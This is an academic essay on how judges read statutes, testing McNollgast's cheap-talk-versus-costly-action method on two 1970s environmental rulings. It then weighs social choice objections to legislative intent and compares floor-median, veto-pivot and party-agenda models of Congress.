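McNollgast applied their method to two environmental rulings from the early 1970s. In each case, a court in Washington sided with environmental groups against a federal agency, and critics complained that the court had gone further than Congress had agreed to. McNollgast conclude that the judge in the clean air case misread the statute because he relied mainly on cheap talk, and that the judge in the nuclear power case read the statute correctly because he relied on costly actions. Someone who judged the rulings only by whether they liked environmental regulation would have rated both the same.

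### Keeping clean air clean

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits on outdoor air pollution. Primary standards protect health, and secondary standards protect crops, buildings, visibility and other parts of the "public welfare". Each state had to write a plan for meeting both, and the EPA would approve or reject it.

The Act was less clear about places where the air was already cleaner than the standards required. Suppose the secondary standard for some pollutant is 60 units and a desert county has 10. An EPA regulation allowed the state's plan to let new factories raise the level to 60. The Sierra Club and three other groups sued the head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, arguing that plans had to keep clean air about as clean as it was.

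Each side could quote part of the statute. In the statement of purposes, Congress undertook to "protect and enhance" the nation's air, with no exception for the desert county. In later sections, it told the EPA to set standards strict enough to prevent any known or expected harm, and let the states decide whether to go further.

The groups sued a week before the EPA's deadline for ruling on the plans. In *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus* (1972), Judge John Pratt ruled one day before the deadline and ordered the agency to reject any plan that allowed "significant deterioration" of clean air. Besides the statement of purposes, he relied on five pieces of evidence. The political scientist Shep Melnick listed them in a 1983 book, and McNollgast classify them one by one.

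| What Pratt cited | How McNollgast class it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A 1969 guideline in which federal officials wrote that significant deterioration would conflict with the words "protect and enhance" | Costly but irrelevant | It concerned the Air Quality Act of 1967, which gave the government no power to set national standards |
| Testimony in 1970 by the health secretary and his deputy that the new bill would not let air quality decline | Cheap talk | Nobody could hold them to it |
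| The Senate committee's 1970 report, requiring plans to maintain clean air "to the maximum extent practicable" | Costly, but misread | Pratt stopped quoting too soon |
| A 1971 EPA text declaring that the national standards did not permit significant deterioration anywhere | Costly, but evidence against Pratt | The EPA withdrew it |
| Members of Congress disagreeing with the EPA at hearings in 1972 | Cheap talk | The committees took no vote and reached no common position |

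The Senate report is the most important because its writers were acting for the chamber. After the sentence Pratt quoted, the committee ruled out deterioration "except under circumstances where there is no available alternative". McNollgast infer that the committee expected some clean areas to get dirtier and specified when this would be acceptable.

Pratt should have included the missing words, but they give the EPA little support. Under the committee's rule, a state that wanted to let the desert county go from 10 to 60 would have to show that it had no alternative, which the EPA's regulation did not require. Pratt barred only "significant" deterioration, although McNollgast write as if he had barred any decline. The committee's position lies between his and the agency's, and is arguably closer to his.

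Two of the other classifications are also open to question. The health secretary and his deputy were explaining a bill that the administration had proposed, and McNollgast elsewhere give some weight to a president's explanation of wording that Congress later enacts. However, the words "protect and enhance" were already law, so they were not the president's own. Pratt quoted the 1971 EPA text as a regulation still in force, to show that the agency was contradicting itself. Even if the EPA had withdrawn it, the agency was outside the enacting coalition and acted after the Act had passed. McNollgast disregard a president's signing statement partly because nobody in Congress negotiated it, and the same is true here.

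### The members who wanted room to grow

McNollgast base their verdict on their account of how the Act won its majority. Ardent supporters of strict environmental laws wrote the first version, including the unqualified statement of purposes. To get enough votes, they then accepted compromises in the specific sections. They had to win over, among others, members from undeveloped regions with very clean air, who wanted their states to be able to attract industry. These members would accept tough limits on what each new factory could emit, but not a rule that the surrounding air could never get worse. By letting the statement of purposes override the later sections, Pratt gave the ardent supporters something they had traded away.

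The Act's structure fits this account. At oral argument before the Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Sierra Club* (1973), the government's lawyer, Lawrence Wallace, pointed out that the EPA "shall approve" any state plan that meets eight listed requirements. None of them deals with air that is already cleaner than the standards. Congress also let states restrict the contents of fuel only when necessary to meet a national standard, which would be an odd limit if state plans also had to keep clean air clean.

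Wallace's argument does not rely on pivotal members, however. McNollgast say reading the text alone could not have settled the case, because two clear parts of the Act contradict each other. Wallace saw no contradiction. He read the statement of purposes as a general aim and the eight requirements as the means Congress chose to pursue it, and a textualist could do the same. Nourse's advice to look for the last decision about the words would also favour the EPA, since the Senate committee's sentence about clean areas does not appear among the requirements Congress enacted.

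McNollgast's own contribution is explaining why the requirements stop where they do, but they offer less evidence for this. Their 1994 article names none of the members from undeveloped regions and refers readers to their earlier work. They are also wrong to suggest that the ardent supporters wrote the 1970 bill's statement of purposes. Pratt traced its phrase "protect and enhance" to the 1967 Act. Wallace used the same fact against him, arguing that Congress had carried the phrase over from a much weaker law. Pratt could answer that officials had publicly interpreted the phrase in 1969, and that Congress kept it a year later without objecting.

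### From "finding" to "detailed statement"

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires every federal agency to consider the environment before it takes a major action. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, took eleven months after NEPA came into force to finish its rules for complying. Environmental groups, some of them already fighting a plant on the Chesapeake Bay, challenged four of those rules in the D.C. Circuit's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971):

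- The board that held hearings on a licence could ignore environmental issues unless somebody raised them.
- Nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation at a hearing announced before March 4, 1971, which was 14 months after NEPA took effect.
- The board could not examine an environmental question for itself if another agency had certified that the plant met its standards.
- If a plant had received its construction permit before NEPA applied, the Commission would not consider changes until the owner asked for an operating licence.

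Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the court, rejected all four. Congress had told agencies to follow NEPA's procedures "to the fullest extent possible", and the Commission thought this left it some discretion. Wright relied mainly on the explanation by the House and Senate negotiators who had written the phrase. The negotiators meant agencies to comply unless another law made compliance impossible, and did not want agencies to escape the procedures by reading their own powers narrowly. McNollgast give heavy weight to this kind of evidence.

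McNollgast put even more stress on a change of wording. The Senate first passed a bill that required agencies to make an environmental "finding". Its author, Henry Jackson of Washington, then disagreed with Edmund Muskie of Maine, who was also sponsoring a water pollution bill. Muskie's bill relied on specialised agencies to set standards, whereas Jackson's made each agency responsible for the harm its own decisions might do. The two senators settled their differences by replacing "finding" with "detailed statement", among other changes.

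Muskie had the revised text printed in the Congressional Record (1969). It would require an official to write a statement describing a project's effects on the environment, any harm the agency could not avoid, and the alternatives. The official would first have to get comments from agencies with relevant expertise, and the statement would then have to accompany the proposal through the agency's usual reviews. Muskie also asked for a recorded vote on a related part of his own bill, to instruct the Senate's negotiators to insist on the agreed wording.

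An official could make a "finding" just by asserting that a power plant would do no serious damage, but a detailed statement gives other people the material they need to disagree. Wright asked what purpose the statement could serve if the hearing board was free not to read it. The history of the wording supports him, because senators had bargained over the requirement for a statement and then voted to protect it. McNollgast conclude that an agency must always write the statement and take it into account.

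### The concession to Muskie

Another part of the compromise counts against the ruling on the Commission's third rule. The senators added a clause, now section 104 of NEPA, under which the Act's procedures do not affect an agency's specific legal duty to act, or refrain from acting, "contingent upon" another agency's certification. Under Muskie's bill, the Commission could not license a plant that discharged into a river or bay until the state certified that it met water quality standards. The Commission took this to mean that a certificate settled the question of water quality. Wright held that the certificate showed only that a plant met a minimum standard, and that the Commission still had to consider whether to demand cleaner water.

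Jackson, however, had told the Senate that under the compromise a licensing agency "will not have to make a detailed statement on water quality" once the state has certified the plant. When Muskie presented the final version of the water bill in March 1970, he said it would not excuse agencies from NEPA for effects "not associated with water quality standards", which implies that it did excuse them for water quality itself. *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971), an unsigned comment on the ruling in the Environmental Law Reporter, calls these statements quite clear and notes that Wright dismissed the history as "meager". The commentator thought section 104 could reasonably be read either way, and that Wright had really decided the point by looking at the purpose of the whole Act.

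On McNollgast's own principles, Jackson's statement should count for a lot. He was the bill's floor manager, and he was explaining a deal he had made with Muskie, whose objections stood in the bill's way. If he had described the deal wrongly, Muskie could have corrected him before the vote. Yet McNollgast say the Commission relied only on loose readings of "cheap talk, such as floor debates", while they treat conversations between the same two senators as reliable when Wright cites them. Jackson's account is compatible with the words the Senate approved, so they could not dismiss it by replying that votes outrank statements, which applies only when the two conflict.

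A judge who followed the method strictly would therefore have let the Commission rely on certificates for water quality. The Commission would still have lost the rest of the third rule, because that rule deferred to certificates about every kind of pollution and the Commission could name no other law that made its licences depend on a certificate. The rulings against its other three rules would stand.

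This disagreement shows a weakness in the whole test. McNollgast chose both cases and classified the evidence themselves, knowing how each judge had ruled. They had no independent record of what either coalition had agreed to, so they could not check whether their method had found the right answer. A more convincing test would cover many statutes and have several readers classify the evidence without knowing the outcome. The only outside check McNollgast offer is what Congress did next.

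### When Congress leaves a ruling alone

McNollgast use the Sierra Club case to argue that a court may have misread a statute even if Congress does not overturn its reading.

An appeals court upheld Pratt without writing an opinion, and in 1973 the Supreme Court divided equally, which left his ruling in force, as Wright recounted in a later case. The EPA rejected the state plans that failed to protect clean air. It then published four alternative sets of rules for comment to work out what "significant deterioration" meant, according to the D.C. Circuit (1976).

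McNollgast report that opponents introduced measures to remove the requirement in 1976 and 1977, with support from the president and the most important senators. They failed because the members who controlled the veto gates in the House had wanted the requirement all along. In 1970 those members had to give it up to get any bill. After 1972 they had it already, and could keep it by refusing to act. In the five-member chamber, an older law changed the outcome although nobody's preferences had changed, and here Pratt's ruling did the same. Congress's failure to reverse a ruling may mean only that someone with the power to block a correction likes the result. (Political scientists have built models of how far a court can go before Congress is able to stop it.)

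McNollgast's logic is sound, but the history is less tidy than they make it. They name the president as Richard Nixon, who had resigned in 1974. By 1976 the Senate's Public Works Committee had its own version of a rule against deterioration, and Senator Frank Moss of Utah disputed Muskie's defence of it in that year's Congressional Record. Utah's other senator, Jake Garn, complained in the Congressional Record (1977) that the previous year's final bill had reached the Senate in three or four copies with handwritten additions. Utah had plenty of clean air, so their objections fit McNollgast's account of who opposed the requirement, although both senators objected years after the 1970 bargain.

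In 1977 Congress responded by writing the prevention of significant deterioration into the Clean Air Act, and listed among its aims economic growth that would preserve clean air. That does not prove Pratt right about the 1970 act, since anyone who wanted a looser rule now had to bargain from his ruling. The Sierra Club case is therefore a better example of a court changing the terms of a negotiation than of Congress failing to respond.

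Congress also responded to *Calvert Cliffs*. The Commission stopped issuing operating licences while it rewrote its rules, and in 1972 Congress allowed temporary licences. McNollgast plausibly explain this as a correction of the Commission's overreaction, not of Wright's reading. But later that year Congress took up another water pollution bill. Muskie defended its exemptions from NEPA in the Congressional Record (1972), quoting what Jackson had said when the Senate debated NEPA. The resulting law forbade licensing agencies to use NEPA to impose their own limits on discharges into water.

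McNollgast say that later legislative action supports their verdicts on both judges, Wright and Pratt. If that action is evidence of what the earlier law meant, the 1972 water law counts against Wright on water quality, and the 1977 amendments count for Pratt. If it is not evidence, because a later Congress is striking a new bargain, the attempts to repeal Pratt's rule cannot show that he misread the old bargain.

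## What if the coalition never agreed?

McNollgast's conclusions about the clean air and nuclear power cases assume that each coalition had reached an agreement for the judge to find. Some political scientists and judges think that often no such agreement exists, and the simplest version of their argument involves only three voters.

### Three senators and no winner

Suppose three senators must choose among three responses to a storm: grants for small farms, loans for farms of any size, and no bill.

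- The small-farm senator likes grants best, then loans, then no bill.
- The large-farm senator likes loans best. He would rather have no bill than grants that go only to his growers' smaller competitors.
- The budget senator wants no bill. If there has to be one, he prefers grants, because fewer farms would qualify.

Grants beat loans by two votes to one, and loans beat passing no bill by the same margin. But passing no bill beats grants, because the large-farm senator and the budget senator both prefer it. Whatever the three choose, two of them would rather have something else. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the senators vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third, the result depends entirely on the order in which they consider the options.

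| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants against loans | Grants | Grants against no bill | No bill |
| Loans against no bill | Loans | Loans against grants | Grants |
| No bill against grants | No bill | No bill against loans | Loans |

Congress usually settles amendments before it votes on passing a bill, so "no bill" comes last, as in the top row. If the small-farm senator anticipates that final vote and votes for loans in the first round, loans win, and the bill then passes with her vote and the large-farm senator's. Congress enacts loans, although two of the three senators would have preferred grants. The record also shows her voting against grants for small farms, and McNollgast tell judges to trust votes above everything else.

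In his 1992 article *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*, Kenneth Shepsle concluded from results like these that legislative intent is "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". If the same senators with the same wishes could have passed grants, loans or nothing, it is hard to say that they collectively wanted loans.

Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became a federal judge, had already used the point in 1983 to argue for limits on what judges do. He argued that legislators have wishes but nobody can reliably add them up, and that the outcome depends on who controls the agenda and who trades votes. He concluded that a judge cannot work out how Congress would have decided a question it left open. As Boudreau, Lupia and colleagues summarise his rule in *What Statutes Mean* (2007), courts should apply the text where it is clear and otherwise fall back on judge-made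 common law.

### What Arrow and McKelvey proved

Both writers relied on a branch of mathematics called social choice theory, and above all on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose at least two people are ranking at least three options. Arrow proved that no method of combining their rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
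- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single member always gets his or her way.
- The group ranking is consistent, so if grants beat loans and loans beat no bill, grants also beat no bill.

Majority voting can produce inconsistent choices, as the example of the three senators shows. Arrow proved that every alternative must also fail in some way.

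Arrow's theorem does not establish how often the failure happens. This is the main objection to Shepsle in *Lost in Translation* (2005), by the political scientist Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, one of the three McNollgast authors. Shepsle had written that the incoherence would "often" leave a group with no best option. Arrow's proof needed only one combination of rankings that causes the failure, and real legislatures might never produce that combination.

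They go too far in the other direction when they write that the theorem allows every condition to hold for all but one combination of rankings. Three senators can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of those, or one in 18, produce a cycle under majority voting. The share would grow with more voters and options if all rankings were equally likely, but legislators' rankings are not random. Cycles cannot occur when a policy varies along one line and each member prefers options closer to his or her ideal point, which is why the five-member chamber could settle on a limit of 200 acres. Adding a different kind of option, such as loans, makes a cycle possible.

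The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, including one that every voter likes less than the starting point. This holds when policies vary in at least two ways, such as the size of the farm and the size of the grant, and no position beats all the others.

Suppose the three senators begin with grants for small farms. One majority votes for no bill instead, and another majority prefers loans to no bill. Someone then proposes the grants plus a compulsory inspection of every barn, an inspection that all three senators consider a waste of money. The small-farm senator and the budget senator still prefer this to loans, so it passes. All three are now worse off than they were with the grants alone.

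McKelvey's theorem shows that a series of majority votes can lead to any outcome, but not that this happens in any actual legislature. It assumes that someone can keep proposing votes and that voters never look ahead. The two senators who voted to scrap the grants would have kept them if they had foreseen the barn inspections.

Mackie describes how the political scientist William Riker's 1982 book made the view that voting outcomes are arbitrary and meaningless nearly orthodox, though many social choice theorists never accepted it. The theorems do not require that conclusion. Easterbrook's narrower claim is harder to dismiss, because even if cycles are rare, he needs to show only that a judge cannot tell what a bargaining legislature would have done next.

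### Why laws stay put

Shepsle himself had already given one of the best replies. In 1979, and again with Barry Weingast in 1981, he argued that legislative rules prevent most cycles by limiting which options members can vote on. He called the result a structure-induced equilibrium, a policy that cannot lose to any option the rules allow, given who can block or pass that option.

Suppose only the agriculture committee may propose farm grants, and its chair refuses to. The banking committee proposes loans, and the rules forbid amendments. A majority prefers loans to no bill, so the loans pass, and nobody else can put grants to a vote. The loan Act is now stable, even though the senators' preferences still form a cycle.

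McNollgast rely on the argument that the majority party in each chamber chooses rules that it finds useful, that those rules produce stable decisions, and that a reader who knows the rules can work out who shaped the law. But here the rules produce stability by keeping a more popular option off the floor. That explains why loans won, but it gives a judge no reason to think that most senators would have chosen loans over grants.

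Riker further objected that legislators choose their own rules and the losers have reason to change them, so the rules should be as unstable as the policies. Lupia and McCubbins answer that some obstacles to change do not come from rules. Legislators have limited time and attention, and they cannot be sure what a new policy will do.

In one of their examples, three legislators consider replacing an existing policy. If change takes no effort, many alternatives can win two votes. Far fewer can win if the effort uses up a quarter of one legislator's maximum possible gain and half of another's. If the first legislator's share rises to three-quarters, no alternative can win. Easterbrook had made a similar point in 1992, writing that this kind of theory "needs a theory of scarcity".

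Uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose nobody knows how grants would work in practice, and all three senators dislike the risk enough to rank grants last. Loans then beat both grants and no bill, and the cycle disappears.

This explains why laws tend to survive once Congress has passed them, but it helps less with interpretation. Lupia and McCubbins treat the shared judgement that change is not worth the trouble as a kind of common intent. When a judge reads a new statute, however, Congress did go to the trouble, and the judge needs to know why it passed this law and not another. Lupia and McCubbins claim only that social choice theory cannot prove legislative intent meaningless, and they are right about that.

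McNollgast's other reply is that contracts have meanings even though the parties want different things and might have signed something else. Nourse argues similarly in *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, where she calls the opposing view "cheap intent skepticism". She says that groups make decisions, and that a reader can look for the meaning of a decision without imagining a group mind. This is a good answer for the loan Act, because the small-farm and large-farm senators both preferred loans to nothing and voted accordingly, so a judge can enforce what they agreed to. But this answer does not help when the parties signed without agreeing.

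### Disagreeing on purpose

Jorgensen and Shepsle set out this harder problem in 1994 without relying on cycles. They imagine a coalition of two factions that need each other's votes. One wants to protect clean air without exception (A), and the other wants to allow some deterioration where the air is very clean (B). Each prefers no bill to one containing only the other's approach. The table lists the five ways the factions could write the law.

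| What the law contains | How the factions see it |
|---|---|
| A alone | The second faction would block it |
| B alone | The first faction would block it |
| A compromise between A and B | Both might accept it, if they can find one |
| Both A and B, in separate parts | Each gets the words its supporters demanded |
| Neither A nor B | Nobody has to give way |

When the factions put both A and B into the law, they know that the two may conflict one day. They turn down a compromise, if there is one, and gamble on what whoever interprets the law will decide. Jorgensen and Shepsle compare this to preferring a 50-50 chance of $100 to a certain $50.

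The word "small" in the storm relief Act may have been a gamble of this kind. Suppose the sponsor wanted a limit of 800 acres and the holdout wanted 200. Settling on 400 would have been worth 50 to each of them, compared with 100 for getting their own number and nothing for getting the other's. If each thought a court was 60% likely to take their side, each expected 60 from leaving the word undefined, so both turned down the 400. At least one of them was too optimistic, but neither had to find out until the farmer with 300 acres sued.

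If that happened, the sponsor and the holdout made no bargain about the farmer. McNollgast's imaginary author, the fictitious decisionmaker, would have an opinion about 300 acres, but the two legislators had opposite opinions and agreed only to let someone else choose. Jorgensen and Shepsle conclude that judges must discard the imaginary author, because a single mind cannot be incoherent in this way.

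Silence in a statute raises the same difficulty. A judge who fills an accidental gap may be completing the coalition's agreement, but if the coalition left the gap deliberately, the judge is adding a term it refused to write. McNollgast's point that nobody passes a law to change nothing does not help here, because the coalition may have had to leave one question unanswered to pass the rest.

The example of the two factions closely resembles the dispute in *Sierra Club v. Ruckelshaus*. If the coalition of 1970 deliberately enacted a contradiction, Judge Pratt settled a question that Congress had left to the courts, rather than undoing a compromise, when he sided with the ardent supporters. Jorgensen and Shepsle offer no evidence that this happened. They accept that most gaps and contradictions may be ones nobody thought worth fixing, and call this an empirical question. Justice Antonin Scalia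 guessed in 1989 that in the vast majority of cases Congress had not thought about the disputed point.

McNollgast deal with deliberate vagueness in a footnote. They accept that a coalition will sometimes enact a "policy lottery" so that an agency or a court takes the blame for an unpopular decision. In that case, they say, the legislative history shows that Congress delegated broad authority and where the limits of that authority lie. Judges can then debate whether to strike the law down, defer to the agency, or narrow the choice using principles of their own.

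This answer deserves more than a footnote. The record can show that a gap was deliberate, for example if the drafters wrote a limit of 400 acres and then crossed it out. It can also show which outcomes each side would not have risked. The sponsor would not have voted for a bill that might exclude a 50-acre farm, and the holdout would not have voted for one that might cover a 5,000-acre farm. Jorgensen and Shepsle overlook this evidence when they write that the canons leave no room for deliberate inconsistency.

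But the concession in the footnote is substantial. The method cannot determine who should win between 200 and 800 acres, and the farmer's case falls in that range. McNollgast leave the choice among the remaining options to other theories of what courts should do. Jorgensen and Shepsle add that even a record stripped of cheap talk may contain the same contradiction as the statute. The House and Senate managers who gave different answers about the same clause may both have been accurately reporting what their side believed it had won.

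### The price of the package

Most statutes contain many provisions, and legislators usually vote on all of them together. To know whether Congress wanted one part of a ten-part bill, a judge would need a vote comparing the whole bill with a version without that part. Congress rarely holds such votes, so the judge usually knows only that the coalition accepted the bill as a whole. Jorgensen and Shepsle call this problem the omnibus paradox.

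Suppose a group of coastal senators dislike the storm relief grants but vote for the Act because it also pays for harbour repairs. They value the repairs at 4 and the grants at -3, so the Act leaves them better off by 1. A court later extends the grants to the farmer whose crop burned and to others like him, which lowers the grants' value to the senators to -5. The Act now leaves them worse off by 1, and they would not have voted for it on those terms.

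This problem arises when a judge stretches a provision to cover something new, which Jorgensen and Shepsle describe as raising the price after the sale. It does not arise when the judge applies the provision's plain words, because the coastal senators knew what those words said when they accepted the deal.

It also exposes a weakness in the comparison with contracts. In the dock strike example, the carrier could have charged a slightly higher price for taking on the risk. A court that extends farm grants has no matching benefit to give the coastal senators. McNollgast could reply that a small extension would not have broken the deal, and in this example an extension that left the senators worse off by less than 1 would be safe. But a judge would need to know how close each faction came to rejecting the deal, and few politicians put that on the record.

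### From intent to communication

These arguments have influenced people who do not accept Shepsle's conclusion. According to Manning (2015), most of textualism's rivals also start from the idea that, in hard cases, judges cannot expect to discover what Congress actually decided. McCubbins also moved some way toward this view.

Boudreau, McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance* (2005), argue that judges should stop looking for what legislators actually had in mind. They borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people make sense of almost anything by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. A driver who sees the car ahead signal left assumes its driver wants to turn left, without knowing anything about that driver's thoughts. People do the same with companies, juries and stock markets, and the three scholars think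 judges should do it with Congress.

*What Statutes Mean* builds a fuller theory on this. A speaker compresses a thought into words, and a listener expands the words back into a thought. The listener recovers the speaker's thought only if the method of expansion matches the method of compression, so a judge has to know how Congress produces the words of a statute.

One example is a federal law on toxic waste that defines "disposal" as the "discharge, deposit, injection, dumping, spilling, leaking, or placing" of waste. Judges traditionally assume that every word in a statute adds something, and in *Carson Harbor Village v. Unocal* (2001) a federal appeals court tried to give each of these words a separate meaning. Boudreau and colleagues point out that people, including legislators, often repeat themselves to make sure others understand.

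Under the 2007 article's approach, the judge imagines listening in on the legislators and trusts only what they themselves had reason to trust. The article keeps the penalties and costly actions that McNollgast described as reasons for trust, and adds that a listener can believe a speaker who shares her interests or whose claims a rival is likely to check. The holdout could rely on a senator from a neighbouring state with the same kind of farms, or on a sponsor who knew that the budget committee would examine his figures.

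However, the article still relies on intent. The 2005 article quotes with approval Oliver Wendell Holmes's statement that "we ask only what the statute means". Two years later, the argument is again that the true meaning of the words is what their source meant, and that the judge's job is to discover the meaning the legislature intended. Treating Congress as if it had aims also brings back something very like the imaginary author whom Jorgensen and Shepsle wanted to discard.

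The article's model of communication assumes one speaker with one thought. Its diagram shows a man called George telling an idea to a man called Dick. But a statute may have several speakers, and they may have chosen a word because it let them avoid agreeing. If the sponsor and the holdout chose "small" for that reason, they could have been sincere with each other, and anyone listening in would have heard that they knew they disagreed about whether "small" included a farmer with 300 acres.

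## Which lawmakers are decisive?

Even when a bill's supporters reach an agreement, a judge who follows McNollgast has to work out how much each of them could insist on. Some political scientists think the middle member of the chamber decides how far a law goes. Others think it is the senators who can sustain a filibuster or a veto, or the leaders of the majority party. McNollgast call all of these lawmakers pivotal, which does not help a judge much when their aims differed.

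### Three models of the same Senate

Suppose lawmakers disagree about what percentage of a farmer's loss the government should repay under the storm relief bill. The 100 senators have ideal points from 1% to 100%, with one senator at each whole percentage. The president worries about the cost and would like 10%. An older law already repays 30%.

The floor median model gave the five-member chamber a limit of 200 acres when its members could amend freely. In the Senate example, the median lies between senators 50 and 51, so the new law pays 50.5%, and it would pay the same if the older law had paid 5% or 95%. The president and the filibuster do not affect the result in this model.

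They are central to Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), which argues that the decisive vote is the one that ends a filibuster or overrides a veto, not the one that gives a bill a bare majority. In the example, a bill to pay 50.5% would survive a filibuster, because senator 41 is closer to 50.5 than to 30 and would supply the 60th vote to end debate. But the president would veto it. An override takes 67 votes, so the supporters need everyone from senator 34 upwards. Senator 34 prefers 34%, so she will reject anything further from that figure than the older law's 30%. The new law can therefore pay no more than 38%.

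The filibuster matters when the older law is generous. If it pays 65%, most senators want to cut it, and the president will sign a cut. The supporters still need 60 votes to end debate, so they need every senator from 1 to 60. Senator 60 prefers 60%, five points below the older law, so she will accept a cut to 55% but no further.

If the older law pays between 34% and 60%, Congress cannot change it. Senator 34 would help sustain a veto of any increase, and senator 60 would help filibuster any cut. Political scientists call this range the gridlock interval. The further the older law is outside this range, the more Congress can change it. If it pays less than 17.5% or more than 69.5%, the pivots dislike it enough to accept 50.5%.

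McCubbins developed the party model with Gary Cox in *Legislative Leviathan* (1993) and *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They argue that members win and lose elections partly on their party's record, so they give their leaders the power to keep damaging bills off the floor. Their model describes the House, where the majority's leaders control the schedule, but applying it to the same 100 senators makes the comparison easier.

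Suppose the median member of the majority party wants the law to pay 70%. The party's leaders expect any bill they let onto the floor to end up at 50.5%. If the older law pays 60%, it is only 10 points from what the party wants, whereas the new one would be 19.5 points away, so the leaders block the bill. They do the same for every older law from 50.5% to 89.5%, because each is at least as close to 70% as 50.5% is.

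| What the older law pays | Floor median model | Pivot model | Party model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| 30% | 50.5% | 38% | 50.5% |
| 45% | 50.5% | No change | 50.5% |
| 55% | 50.5% | No change | No change |
| 65% | 50.5% | 55% | No change |
| 80% | 50.5% | 50.5% | No change |
| 95% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 50.5% |

The party and pivot models can both be true. If they are, Congress could change only laws that paid less than 34% or more than 89.5%.

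### How far was the Act meant to go?

Suppose the older law paid farmers 30% of their losses, and the new Act promises them "a fair share" without giving a number. The Department of Agriculture pays 38%, and a farmer sues for 50%. A judge using the floor median model would rule for the farmer. So would a judge using the party model, because the leaders had no reason to block an increase. A judge using the pivot model would rule for the Department, because senator 34 preferred the older law to paying 50%, and without her vote the president's veto would have stood.

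If the president had wanted 90%, he would have signed a bill paying 50.5%, and the farmer would win under all three models. The senators and the words of the Act would be the same, but nobody would have needed senator 34's vote. Family leave is a similar case, which MIT OpenCourseWare slides on Krehbiel's model use as an example of gridlock caused by a veto. President George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave bills in 1990 and 1992, and President Bill Clinton signed one in 1993.

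In the pivot model, a decisive senator may gain nothing from the law that needed her vote. Senator 34 likes the new Act, which pays 38%, exactly as much as the older law, which paid 30%. A judge who asked what she liked best would answer 34%, which is not what Congress enacted. The judge can infer from her vote where the increase had to stop, but its size also depended on the senators who wanted more. The model assumes that she can only accept or reject an offer. A holdout who can bargain, like the one who got the word "small" into the Act, may get a better deal, so in practice a judge might conclude only that the Act was meant to pay no more than 38% and perhaps somewhat less.

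The party model also has a consequence for a judge reading the Act. In the version above, every bill that reaches the floor ends up at the median, so the leaders have no effect on what the Act pays. They influence policy by keeping other bills from a vote. Cox and McCubbins use this point, applied to a series of votes on different issues, to answer the objection that a party cannot pull a law away from the floor median. Suppose three older laws pay 30% for hail damage, 60% for floods and 80% for frost. A chamber that voted on all three would set each at 50.5%. If the leaders allow a vote only on hail, the three laws pay an average of 63.5%.

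A judge should therefore be careful in interpreting what an Act leaves out. If the new Act covers only hail, McNollgast would fill the gap by asking what the enacting coalition would have wanted for frost. If the judge instead follows the wishes of a floor majority, farmers with frozen crops lose money that the party's leaders protected by blocking a vote. McNollgast could reply that the leaders also belonged to the coalition, since they let the bill through. But the judge would then have to know that the leaders had blocked a vote on frost rather than overlooked the issue.

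Congress sometimes passes a law that, according to a model, could not pass. With a party median of 70, for example, the party model cannot explain why Congress would cut payments below the 65% set by an older law. The party's members may have wanted less than the judge thought, or the leaders may have received something in return on another bill. A judge would need to find out which explanation is right before using the model to interpret the Act.

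### Testing the models on real votes

To test any of these models, researchers have to place legislators on a line, usually by using recorded votes. In *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, Poole and Rosenthal (1993) explain one common method, in which they treat each vote as a choice between two points and assume that legislators usually choose the nearer one. A computer then finds the positions for legislators and proposals that best fit all the votes. Poole and Rosenthal used two dimensions to study railway regulation in the 1880s, but tests of the models in this section mostly use one.

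Part of Krehbiel's evidence is that winning coalitions are usually bipartisan and larger than a bare majority. He also measured the gridlock interval and used it to explain how much Congress gets done. He concluded that divided party control of Congress and the White House makes little difference to the number of laws, because gridlock is common even when one party controls both. Large coalitions are limited evidence for his theory because the floor median model can also produce them. In that model, replacing a law that pays 10% with one that pays 50.5% wins about 70 votes.

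Cox and McCubbins counted how often each party is "rolled", meaning that a bill passes although most of the party's members vote against it. In the House, the majority party is rarely rolled and the minority party much more often. They also found that most bills moved policy towards the majority party's median member. After the House adopted Speaker Thomas Reed's 1890 rules to stop the minority obstructing business, over 80% of bills reaching final passage in a typical Congress did so, according to a passage quoted in the study notes on adambrown.info.

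However, these figures don't show that the leaders' control of the agenda is the cause. A majority party may win most votes simply because its members agree and outnumber the other side. Cox, Thad Kousser and McCubbins tried to separate the two explanations by studying two state legislatures in which control of the agenda changed without much change in membership. According to adambrown.info's summary, majorities were rolled less often when they controlled the agenda, although the effects were smaller than one might expect from the party model. Shor and Kistner found that the Republican majority in Texas was rolled on about one floor vote in 20. Across the states, Democratic majorities had more influence over the agenda than Republican ones, and existing theories do not explain the difference.

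Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg combined party and pivots in a 2003 study of gridlock. A later article, *Preferences, Parties, and Legislative Productivity*, warns that the study covered only a short period. Covering a longer one is also a problem, because the Senate had no rule for ending a filibuster until 1917. The filibuster and veto pivots both help to explain postwar lawmaking, but the filibuster pivot seems to explain little before the 1970s.

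In *Lawmaking and Roll Calls* (2007), the political scientist Joshua Clinton objects that most of these studies use votes to measure what legislators want, then use that measure to explain which bills pass. If party leaders or pivots decide which bills come to a vote, the record contains only the choices they allowed. Clinton argues that this may explain why earlier researchers disagreed. He lists several studies in favour of each model and one that found little support for either.

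Clinton's own test uses the models' predictions about individual votes. If the party's leaders block every bill that would divide the party median from the floor median, those two members should always vote the same way on bills that pass. In the pivot model, senators 34 and 60 should also vote the same way, because any change that divided them would fail. Clinton therefore estimated members' positions using only successful votes on final passage, and checked whether the members who should agree had the same estimated position.

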